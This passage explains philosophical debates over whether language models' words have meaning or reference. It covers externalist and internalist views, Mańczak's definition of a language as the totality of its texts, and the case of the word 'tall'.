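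Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that one can accept externalism and still reject this conclusion. According to externalism, a person can refer to iron without knowing what iron is. It doesn't follow that they can do so without intending to, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a language model has no such intentions. Since knowing little about iron doesn't rule out reference on the externalist view, a critic has to show either that reference requires an intention or that the model lacks one, depending on which of these Mandelkern and Linzen deny.

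Internalists, unlike externalists, hold that meaning depends on what happens in the speaker's mind. If meaning depends on conscious experience of things like iron and towers, a model trained only on text presumably has no meanings of its own. But some internalists think meaning lies in how concepts relate to each other. They would ask whether a model connects "iron" with being heavy, rusting and attracting magnets, and whether it uses those connections in reasoning. Probes and interventions could help answer that, although they couldn't show that "iron" refers to anything.

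*Language Models Model Language* (2025) rejects the demand for such a connection with the world. It follows the linguist Witold Mańczak in defining a language as the totality of its texts, so a model that has mastered the patterns in those texts has mastered the language. On this definition, a false statement about the Eiffel Tower is not a failure of language. But the definition doesn't answer Bender and Koller, because it leaves out the connection they are asking about.

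Mandelkern and Linzen's argument is strongest for names, because a chain of uses can link a name to one particular tower. It is harder to apply to "tall", since a tall box is much shorter than a tall tower and no single object or substance fixes the word's meaning. A model can learn from text that people call 300-metre towers tall and 30-centimetre ones short. Whether the model's "tall" then means what ours does depends on how much of the word's meaning lies in those comparisons and how much in seeing that one thing is taller than another.
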